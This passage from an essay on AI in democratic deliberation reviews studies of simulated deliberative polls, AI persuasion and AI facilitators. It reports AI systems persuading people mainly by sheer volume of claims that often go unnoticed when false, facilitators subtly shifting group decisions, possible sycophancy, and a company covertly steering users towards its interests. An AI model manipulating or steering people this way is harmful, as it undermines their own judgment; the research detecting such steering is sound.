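As tested, the machine also only partly meets the conditions for people having the final say. Participants could rate every statement badly, but the procedure always chose a winner. An option to reject all the statements would be easy to add. Zaghouani proposes that participants explicitly approve the statement, with a right of veto, and be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To trace where a clause came from, the system would remove one person's contribution, rewrite the statement and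 compare the two versions.

It is also unclear whether a different AI would lead the same people to the same statement. Tessler and colleagues compared their machine with a version that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, without special training. They found evidence that their machine performed better, so the choice of model makes some difference to the quality of the statements. They don't report whether it changes which positions groups endorse. Tessler and colleagues say that anyone could build a similar machine from ordinary chatbots, so this has become easier to test. Researchers could give the same opinions to machines built on several companies' models and let the participants vote on all the resulting statements together. In the abortion example, that would also make it more likely that Q reached the ballot.

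## Can simulated deliberation replace real participants?

The Habermas Machine already simulates part of a deliberation, because one of its models predicts how the participants would vote. Some researchers have tried simulating the participants as well. They give a language model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Busan who supports a certain party, and instruct it to answer as that person would. These persona agents cost little to run, whereas the Dallas poll took four days of 523 people's time.

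An accurate simulation would predict what a public would conclude after deliberating, without the public having to deliberate, which would make it a modest, practical version of simulated idealization. Researchers can check such predictions against real deliberative polls.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, set two requirements for a simulation that stands in for a public. Each group of agents should hold the same opinions as the matching group in the population, and the agents' discussion should affect their conclusions. The team tested six language models on both requirements.

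### Persona agents as survey respondents

The team gave the models 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The agents chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, which came from two national surveys of about 3,000 respondents each.

Agents running on GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, missed the survey results by 31 percentage points on average. Almost all of them preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of Koreans. Only 11% preferred tax breaks for families over cash payments, compared with 56% of Koreans. Agents running on the other five models missed by 23 to 31 points. Guessing an even split on every question would have given an average error of about nine points.

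The agents also did only about as well as chance at matching the direction of differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as older against younger people, the GPT-6 Sol agents matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. The other ten were ties.

Agents with the same background gave answers that were too alike. When the team used the original questionnaire, which offered eight or nine options on some questions, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices about 46% of the time. Two real people with the same background did so 4% to 8% of the time.

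Changing the wording, the answer format or the country did not fix this. On a question about abortion, 97% of simulated Americans took the same side, compared with 61% in a Pew Research Center survey. An AI that used these agents to decide how to answer the girl would treat Americans as nearly unanimous.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

To test whether agents influence one another, Jang and colleagues put them in rooms of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. The team privately asked the agents for their positions before the debate and after each round.

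The debates looked like real deliberation. Agents responded to one another's points, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. On six of the seven questions, an initially even split became a clear majority.

The team then reran the same rooms with the agents isolated. Each agent still spoke three times, but it saw only its own earlier contributions. This table shows the average number of the six GPT-6 Sol agents that favoured the stated position at the end. Every room started with three in favour.

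| Position | After a debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Give families tax breaks instead of cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ease income limits on housing loans | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| Use stronger penalties to protect the environment | 2.50 | 1.95 |

The simulated groups ended with nearly the same positions whether or not the agents heard one another, and this held for five of the six models. So a change in positions during a simulated debate is not evidence that the agents persuaded each other. Researchers who saw only the debates would have attributed these changes to discussion, though they also happened without it.

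Generating arguments seems to have been enough to shift the agents towards one side. When the team repeated the survey question without letting the agents speak, 16% of answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to evenly split. After speaking, the agents moved towards the side that most of the model's personas had initially chosen. On six of the seven questions, rooms that started unanimous for one side ended close to rooms that started unanimous for the other.

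Hearing one another affected the agents most on the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were initially divided. Discussion seems to matter more for people, though the evidence is less direct because nobody has asked a human panel to argue alone for three rounds. In the earlier polls that Fishkin and colleagues cite, participants who only received information changed their views little.

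Adding one line to the prompt for an agent's first turn, reminding it which side it supported, also changed the result. The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6 Sol and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models. So whether a simulated public looks open-minded or stubborn depends largely on how the researcher writes the prompt.

Transcripts of simulated debates can look like good deliberation even when no agent changes its mind. Two language models scored the debates on standard measures of good deliberation, such as whether speakers justify their views and respect others. Debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the others on nearly every measure.

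### The 2017 poll on two nuclear reactors

South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll asked citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were about 29% complete. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session.

The organizing committee published the individual answers to the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could base 498 agents on real respondents. They chose respondents to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

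| | Before information | After information | After deliberation | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

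The real panel recommended resuming construction, but the debates in all six models ended with a majority for halting it. The simulated debates also shifted opinion too much, by up to 18 points, while the real panel's opinion barely changed during its three-day session.

The panel's steady percentages leave out undecided people, who made up 35.8% of the panel before the information stage and only 3.3% by the end. This implies that support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, while support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation seems to have mainly helped undecided people reach a view, and they split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. When the team let agents answer "undecided", at least 13% of the agents would still have had to change their final answer to match the panel.

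The agents did better at telling groups apart than they had in the national surveys. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models picked the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. The reactor records included each person's party, which the other profiles lacked, and this may explain the improvement. The agents' average error for a group was still between 10 and 32 points, depending on the model.

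Telling agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the final shares closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%. But the agents were mostly copying those answers. Many had come to favour the other side after reading the summaries, and at least 88% of these still ended up on the side given in the prompt.

The agents also gave other participants unusually little weight. The team showed them an argument against their current position and varied only the label naming its source. Among GPT-6 Sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. People in a deliberative poll spend most of their time listening to other participants, so this is a serious defect in a simulated poll.

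All six models correctly gave the real panel's recommendation when the team asked them directly. Having this information did not help them simulate the outcome, and giving the plant a fictional name did not bring any model more than two points closer to the panel.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation was much thinner than the real event, which had expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. They gave each agent only the age, sex, province, occupation and party of the person it represented. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the team could compare only totals, not how each person changed.

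Other design choices could also have moved the agents away from the panel's result. The team wrote its own summaries, each about 340 Korean characters long, so the agents did not read what the panel read. It also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the agents might have weighed the arguments more carefully with it on. A fuller simulation might therefore come closer to the panel's result. But the isolated agents' results do not depend on how well the debate copied the real event, because the debating and isolated agents had the same profiles and summaries.

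### Whether richer personas would close the gap

Evidence from another country suggests that adding a few more facts about each person is not enough. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built personas of the Dallas participants from 13 attributes, including income, housing and party.

 They compared how the personas' answers changed after a briefing with how the real people's answers changed over the event.

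Real and simulated participants differed most clearly in their hostility to the other party. Participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate statements such as the claim that people on the other side are not thinking clearly. Hostility fell by 0.21 points among the real participants but rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas, with increases among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Among personas on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, it fell five to seven times as much as among real participants, and among DeepSeek V3's it hardly changed.

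The comparison is not quite fair, because the real participants deliberated for four days while the personas only read a text. A second experiment is harder to dismiss. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as chess, gardening and the history of pasta, hostility among the personas fell by 0.75 points on both models, more than three times the change among the real participants. As with the isolated Korean agents, the personas' answers changed even without the treatment that was supposed to change them.

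The strongest result in favour of simulation comes from much richer material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They built an agent of each person from the interview and the person's survey answers. They then tested how often the agent matched the person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without having seen those answers.

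| Prediction based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, which fits the poor results from the Korean profiles. The interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap to the person's own consistency. They also roughly halved most of the known distortions, including agents' tendency to be too alike, but they did not help predict what people did in games with real money, where the agents remained more coldly rational than the people.

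Figures for such agents are easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% reported for the interview-based agents is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later, so it does not mean that the agents gave the same answer as their person 85% of the time.

Richer personas would therefore probably fix much of the first problem, the agents' wrong starting opinions, but there is less reason to expect them to fix the second. Park and colleagues tested whether an agent gives the answers its person gives now, so a perfect score would show only that agents can reproduce an ordinary opinion poll, not a deliberative one. No published study appears to have put interview-based agents through a deliberative poll and compared each agent's changes in opinion with its person's.

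Training on people's answers can improve the agents further. A model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2% of answers. To predict considered judgments this way, developers would need to train on the judgments of people who have deliberated. Such a model might extend the results of a real poll to people who weren't there, but someone would have to hold the poll first.

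The two-hour interviews also reduce the savings from simulation, since participants could have spent that time in a small group. But one interview can be used for many questions, so simulation might still be cheaper for an organizer who consults the same people often.

### Models deliberating over questions with answers

Groups of AI models sometimes gain from discussion when the question has a right answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room, where they exchanged short messages until they agreed. The tasks included estimating the number of disks in a jar, judging which papers a scientific conference had accepted, and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup.

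The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers on every task. In the World Cup forecasts, the groups that discussed beat the independent ones on 31 of 44 events, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a betting market. Bettors had the latest news about teams and injuries, while the models' training data ended long before the tournament.

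Discussion helped only when the models were different. In the jar and conference tasks, three copies of the same model did no better after discussion than the average of their separate answers. Mixed groups did worse than the best single model in all three tasks, but the best model was Google's in the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's in the conference task. Someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still prefer a mixed group.

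Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 202 forecasting questions. Larger models from the same three companies read one another's forecasts and reasons, then revised their own. When every model had the same background information, this reduced the mixed groups' error by about 4%, while groups made up of copies of one model did not improve. The 4% gain is statistically significant on its own, but would not be after a strict correction for the study's four comparisons.

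In an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, one true and one false, and human judges chose between them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one claim and the judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

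Debate produced a real but limited gain, given that guessing would score 50%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less to gain from debate than the people did. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

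The team also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as a judge in the majority (25% against 8%). Judges tended to move towards the majority whether it was right or wrong. Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models and given varied personas, improved from 58% to 64% after discussion.

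### Why those results do not carry over to values

Researchers could check whether the mixed groups had improved by counting the disks or waiting for the football results. No such check exists for how an AI should answer the girl. If three models discuss her question and agree that she should decide for herself, they may agree because that is the best answer or because they had similar training. Their agreement alone would not show whether they had reasoned their way to it or drifted towards a mistaken majority.

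Simulating a public is a different task from reasoning well. A good simulation has to reproduce what people would think, including where they disagree with the model, whereas a good forecaster should depart from popular opinion whenever it is wrong.

The data don't rule out that the agents were right about the reactors and the Korean panel was wrong. But a government that accepted the agents' verdict for that reason would be taking an AI's advice about nuclear power, and it could no longer say that it was following what citizens would conclude.

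It would also have to choose which AI to rely on. Using profiles of the same 498 people, one model estimated initial support for resuming construction at 29% and another at 89%. Simulated deliberation fails the first condition for human authority by design, because no people reflect. These results show that it also fails the third, because replacing the AI changes the answer.

The successes with checkable questions are still useful for the factual parts of a moral disagreement. Studies can support or contradict Ben's claim that abortion usually causes lasting depression. A group of different models could check the claim for errors before it reached the other participants, who would still have to decide how much the answer matters.

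### Finding arguments for people to weigh

In the debates studied by Carro and colleagues, AI presented arguments and people judged them. Persona agents could similarly supply arguments before a real deliberation begins. In the Korean debates, agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) also recommends simulated debates as a cheap way to explore arguments before researchers bring in real participants.

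A committee writing a briefing on the abortion question could run simulated debates on several companies' models and compare the reasons with its own draft. It might notice that the draft omits the case of a girl who has no adult she can safely talk to. The members would check the point and decide whether to add it. A bad argument from an agent would waste a little of the committee's time, but a bad prediction of the public's verdict could be used in place of the real one.

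Simulated participants can also test the software that chooses which arguments people see. Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, for online votes in which each voter sees a few arguments that earlier voters submitted. They measured coverage, the share of all the distinct reasons submitted so far that appear in the arguments a voter sees. If earlier voters have given ten reasons and the displayed arguments contain six of them, coverage is 60%.

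In the simulations, coordinated voters could make coverage collapse by flooding the system. The system resisted better when it weighted each link between two arguments by how many people had proposed it. This kind of test doesn't need agents that think like the public, because it only measures how the software responds to particular voting behavior. However, the simulator drew on a fixed list of 30 reasons for each side, so it could not discover a reason missing from the list.

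Agents that debate freely could find new reasons, but nobody has yet shown that they find the reasons that matter to people. Jang and colleagues say they couldn't test this because their surveys recorded opinions, not arguments. Since agents with the same background tend to answer alike, they may well miss unusual views, such as that of the woman who wanted the AI to support religious belief "but only with fellow Christians".

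Researchers could use the transcripts of a completed deliberative poll to test whether simulated deliberation raises the same reasons as real participants. They would give AI agents the same briefing, have them debate, and count how many of the participants' reasons also came up. Until someone runs this test, a committee can use agents to add to its list of arguments, but it would still need to ask people what is missing.

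## Can AI assistance steer what people conclude?

When an AI supplies arguments to a real group or summarizes its discussion, people still do the reflecting, but the AI can influence what they conclude. Suppose a mini-public of a few hundred people is deciding how an AI should answer the Christian girl, and the organizers use a language model at every step.

### Where an AI can enter

| The AI's task | What a participant could notice | What a participant would probably miss |
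|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Loaded wording, or a topic they care about that is absent | The other questions the AI considered and dropped |
| Writing the briefing | An error about something they know well | An argument they have never heard and that the briefing leaves out |
| Interviewing participants | A summary that misstates their view | That other questions would have drawn out a different view |
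| Answering queries | An evasive or obviously partisan answer | A false claim about an unfamiliar subject |
| Summarizing other people | That their own point is missing | A distorted account of what people in other groups said |
| Turning the verdict into training data | Nothing during the event, because this happens afterwards | A condition or reason that drops out along the way |

Participants can catch an AI's mistakes about their own views more easily than its mistakes about other people's. Someone who has just described her values can object if a chatbot gets them wrong, but she has nothing to check against when it tells her what two hundred strangers think. People who talk in one room can at least compare a summary with what they heard. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, and they don't see the predicted rankings used to select the drafts.

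The same limit applied to the stories GPT-4 wrote for the moral graph, since voters could reject a story but couldn't know how persuasive the opposite story would have been. This limit also weakens Christiano's hourly ratings, which can only penalize tampering that somebody detects.

The last row is the hardest for participants to check. The woman who accepted a values card "but only with fellow Christians" would have had to read the published graph to learn that her condition was missing. If a developer trained a model on the graph, she could also ask the model the girl's question, but she could infer little from one answer about what the model had learned.

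### How far an AI can move people when it tries

Researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how talking with an AI that is trying to persuade affects people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

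Some of the human persuaders were the top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Most of them later studied transcripts of their own conversations, practised against the AI that had beaten them, and returned. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

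| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's total effect was therefore about 13 points. In Meta's forum on chatbots, participants' opinions on the secret use of past conversations moved the equivalent of 5 to 12 points more than the control group's, depending on the country. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ, but a short chat with a persuasive AI can apparently shift people's opinions as much as a deliberative poll does on one of its clearer results.

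Most of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. A participant in a mini-public who asks a chatbot about the medical effects of abortion would probably be no better at spotting an error than these people were.

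In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A survey taken straight after a deliberation therefore records the AI's influence near its peak, and training data made from that verdict would include it. A second survey some months later would remove much of that influence, but also some of what people had gained from reflecting.

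These experiments show what an AI can do when instructed to persuade. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot that an organizer provides simply to answer questions.

### DeliberationBench

Influence can be good, since a chatbot may change someone's mind by telling them something true and relevant. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to separate good influence from bad without first agreeing on which political opinions are correct. The benchmark uses deliberative polls as its standard. If talking to a model moves people in the same direction as deliberation moved earlier participants, Hewitt and colleagues count this as initial evidence that the influence is benign.

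The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023: the Dallas poll, two later polls on climate and democratic reform, and the US part of Meta's chatbot forum. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one group of related proposals and one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

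The researchers invited people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. For these discussions, they instructed the models only to keep their name and maker secret. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and about 44% of people said afterwards that talking to the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, though some of that is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice.

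The average shift on each proposal tended to follow the shift in the polls, on both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern, so the discussion seems to have caused the resemblance.

The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats left it practically unchanged (+0.03 points). People's answers had also drawn together in the polls, whereas they became slightly more spread out after the chats. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than the travel group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this.

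### Good influence or similar influence?

If chatting with a model shifts people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is some evidence in the model's favour. The poll's participants had read both sides' arguments and questioned experts, so the chat may well be giving people some of the same reasons.

Two influences can shift opinion in the same direction by different means. Suppose informed participants in a poll moved towards a wealth tax after hearing economists argue about it. A chatbot could produce the same shift by inventing an impressive revenue figure, and it would match the poll equally well. A bad influence could realistically look good in this way, because people in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims.

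The overall pattern can also hide steering on a few questions. A company could push users towards its commercial interests on three of the 65 proposals without much weakening the match on the others. Half of the benchmark's 12 topics concern chatbots, where the makers have the most at stake. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, especially those that benefit the company behind the model.

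A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation, because a model may have information that the poll's briefing left out. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and advise against training models to match the polls, which would make the benchmark useless as a check. They add that polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration, and that their results apply only to Americans.

The comparison therefore shows that the influence is similar, but whether it is good depends on how much one trusts the polls, since nobody has shown that deliberation brings opinions closer to a correct answer. A mismatch with the polls can warn of a problem, but a match doesn't show that the influence is good. Even that warning isn't available for the girl's question, because none of the four polls covered it.

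### AI inside a group discussion

Most procedures involve more than one-to-one conversation, and several trials have tested AI helpers in groups. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with an AI instructed to ask neutral questions about what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The study found no overall effect on how far opinions moved.

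Talking to the AI led more people to change their ratings early. About 30% did so before the discussion began, compared with 17% of the video group. By the end, however, ratings had moved by nearly the same amount in all three conditions: 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the AI, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. The direction of change didn't differ either. Li and colleagues conclude that their AI doesn't systematically steer people.

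That is reassuring about AI interviewers that ask questions, at least on the three policies tested. The groups that had reflected with the AI also had better discussions, and about 62% of them scored above the typical video group. The same Google model questioned the participants and scored the transcripts, so there is some risk that it favoured its own influence. The team found that its scores agreed well with those from another Google model and with human coding of 108 messages.

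Software can run a discussion without contributing to its content. For example, the Stanford platform for online deliberative polls manages the speaking queue, a role that gives it few ways to favour a conclusion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to this platform, a video call with a human moderator, or an in-person meeting with one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. A later trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

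An AI facilitator that summarizes a group's discussion can influence what people conclude. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among nine charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group did one round without AI and one with each of two styles of AI facilitator. The AI didn't significantly increase agreement. But people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the other, than in the rounds without AI.

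This analysis was exploratory and involved 18 comparisons (nine charities for each of two facilitators), but both results had p-values below 0.001, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators had this effect partly because they repeated people's suggestions. If one person proposes an unusual split and the AI restates it in a neat summary, the others may treat it as the starting point. This can happen without the facilitator saying anything false or giving anyone in the group reason to complain.

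The participants preferred having the AI and trusted the process more. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but turn-taking among the three members was no more equal. In another experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups rated AI facilitators above human ones at drawing out information and summarizing. Given Parisi's results, organizers should not take a high rating as evidence that the facilitator had no influence on the outcome.

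### Checking for steering

Parisi and colleagues could detect the shift away from the women's charity only because some rounds had no AI. Anyone who looked at agreement scores or satisfaction would have missed it. The size of the control group also matters. Suppose half of the people without AI would favour one answer to the girl's question, and AI help raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from the final answers, at the usual 5% threshold, the organizers would need this many people in each condition:

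(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That is about three times the size of the Dallas poll. For a 13-point effect, about 225 people would be enough. The number of people needed goes up because people in the same small group influence one another, and goes down if each person's answers are compared before and after. So a typical poll could detect strong steering by an AI, but could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the charity trial.

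Rerunning the procedure with another company's model directly tests whether a different AI would change the result. If the two verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the AI has influenced the outcome. None of these trials repeated a whole procedure, from the choice of question to the verdict, with a second model. Parisi and colleagues came closest in their smaller study, in which 68 groups each worked with three companies' models. The Gemini facilitator led groups to give more to an animal charity than groups gave without AI.

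If the verdicts agree, the models may still share a slant. In DeliberationBench, the six models moved opinion by similar amounts, and no difference between them remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hewitt and colleagues mention other work in which models' political biases were highly correlated. Using models from several companies is therefore better at exposing a bias that one company introduced than one that all the models picked up from similar training data. Only a comparison with a group that had no AI could reveal the shared bias.

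If AI-assisted groups reach a different verdict from a control group, the comparison shows that the AI influenced them. Someone still has to judge whether it steered them or helped them understand the question.

One way to counter this steering is to give people two AI advisers that argue opposite sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. When two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

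The single adviser did more damage when it was wrong than its average suggests. In the 140 sessions where people began with the correct answer and the adviser argued for the false one, only 49.3% were still correct at the end. Debate protected people against this, although its advantage over the single adviser was not statistically significant among the sceptics.

Carro and colleagues also found that debates about science improved people's accuracy, and they report that the benefit carried over to related claims people had not seen debated. Accuracy on the related claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a rise of that size could easily be chance. A weighted vote among human judges helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

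Two advisers cover only the positions that somebody assigns them. One could argue that the girl should decide alone and the other that she should go to her church, and neither would have a reason to mention helping her think it through with someone she trusts. If the advisers are copies of one model, they may also overlook the same facts.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see what the organizers told the AI to do and repeat the procedure. This would reveal an instruction to persuade, but not steering by facilitators like those in the charity trial, whose instructions were meant to be neutral. None of these trials tested whether publishing prompts changes how organizers behave.

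Organizers could also limit how much the AI writes. The persuasion experiments provide unusually direct evidence for this, since the AI's persuasive effect fell by about 4 points when it wrote at human speed and length. People also said they had learned less, so organizers would give up some information along with some persuasion.

Zaghouani suggests letting each participant challenge three clauses of a summary per round, and members of small camps somewhat more, so that a large faction can't drown them out. Nobody has yet tried this in practice.

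### What refusing help would cost

Organizers could avoid most of these problems by not using AI, but groups might then make worse decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and they could find the right answer only by sharing it. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without help and in 56.5% of the groups with an AI facilitator.

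The AI didn't know which candidate was best or how any of them had scored. It summarized the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI.

A group discussing the girl's question has the same difficulty. Perhaps one member has worked on a crisis line and knows what frightened teenagers usually ask next, but she is shy and nobody invites her to speak. A good facilitator, human or AI, would ask her what she knows. Thinking alone is not a neutral alternative, since Li and colleagues also found that people who reflected in writing, without a partner, ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who had watched a video.

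The hiring result doesn't fully carry over to abortion. Groups with an AI were also far more likely to vote unanimously, which earned a bonus in that task if they chose the right candidate. On abortion, a facilitator that makes groups more likely to agree might do so by pressing the minority to give in. The AI also had no information of its own about the candidates, whereas its training data is full of moral argument about abortion.

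A ban does not keep AI influence out either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The DeliberationBench conversations shifted opinions without any instruction to persuade. Participants in a poll that lasts several days can ask a chatbot about the briefing at home in the evening. They would then hear from a single adviser whose prompt the organizers have never seen, with no opposing adviser and no control group.

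The more sensible choice is to give the AI tasks that participants can check. It can run the speaking queue, prompt quiet members, and argue both sides of a factual dispute while people look up the sources. People should choose the question and approve the briefing, and the group should correct any summary before anyone else uses it. When a developer turns the verdict into training data, some participants should read the result and be able to send it back.

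## Why should people who took no part accept the result?

Letting participants correct the record protects the conclusions they reached, but most people an AI affects will never take part. In Dallas, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell sharply among the Democrats who deberated, while opinion in the control group barely changed. A government that followed the deliberators would therefore probably have gone against what most other Democrats still wanted.

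The same could happen with an AI. Suppose a few hundred people deliberate about how it should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and a developer trains it on their verdict. Millions of users might reject the view behind its answers. They might also reject it if the developer simulated the public's reflection instead. Either way, the AI would follow opinions that most people may not hold, on the grounds that people would hold them under better conditions.

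### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, argues against giving mini-publics the power to decide. Their supporters claim that a random sample mirrors the public and that deliberation filters out uninformed and manipulated opinions. Lafont accepts that the sample mirrors the public at the start, but argues that the more deliberation changes the participants' opinions, the less those opinions match everyone else's. Supporters then have to say "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule", and simulated idealization raises the same question.

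Supporters can answer that the sample shows what the rest of us would have concluded if we had been there, but on a contested issue this can't be true of everyone. If 60% of the sample ends up wanting the AI to leave the decision to the girl, the other 40% don't, even though they read the same briefing and deliberated for just as long. Someone who stayed at home doesn't know which side they would have joined.

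Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference "politically blind" when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. By contrast, a voter who knows little about reproductive health can sensibly follow either Planned Parenthood or the Pro-Life Action League, depending on which shares her values. Choosing freely to defer is not enough, in Lafont's view, because citizens who freely handed every decision to a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later take the power back.

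Still, if the person at home has only the 60% figure to go on, she would more likely have joined the majority than the minority. Lafont accepts a similar argument from the political theorist Robert Goodin, that under certain conditions majority rule gives people what they want more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that someone who follows majorities for that reason isn't deferring blindly.

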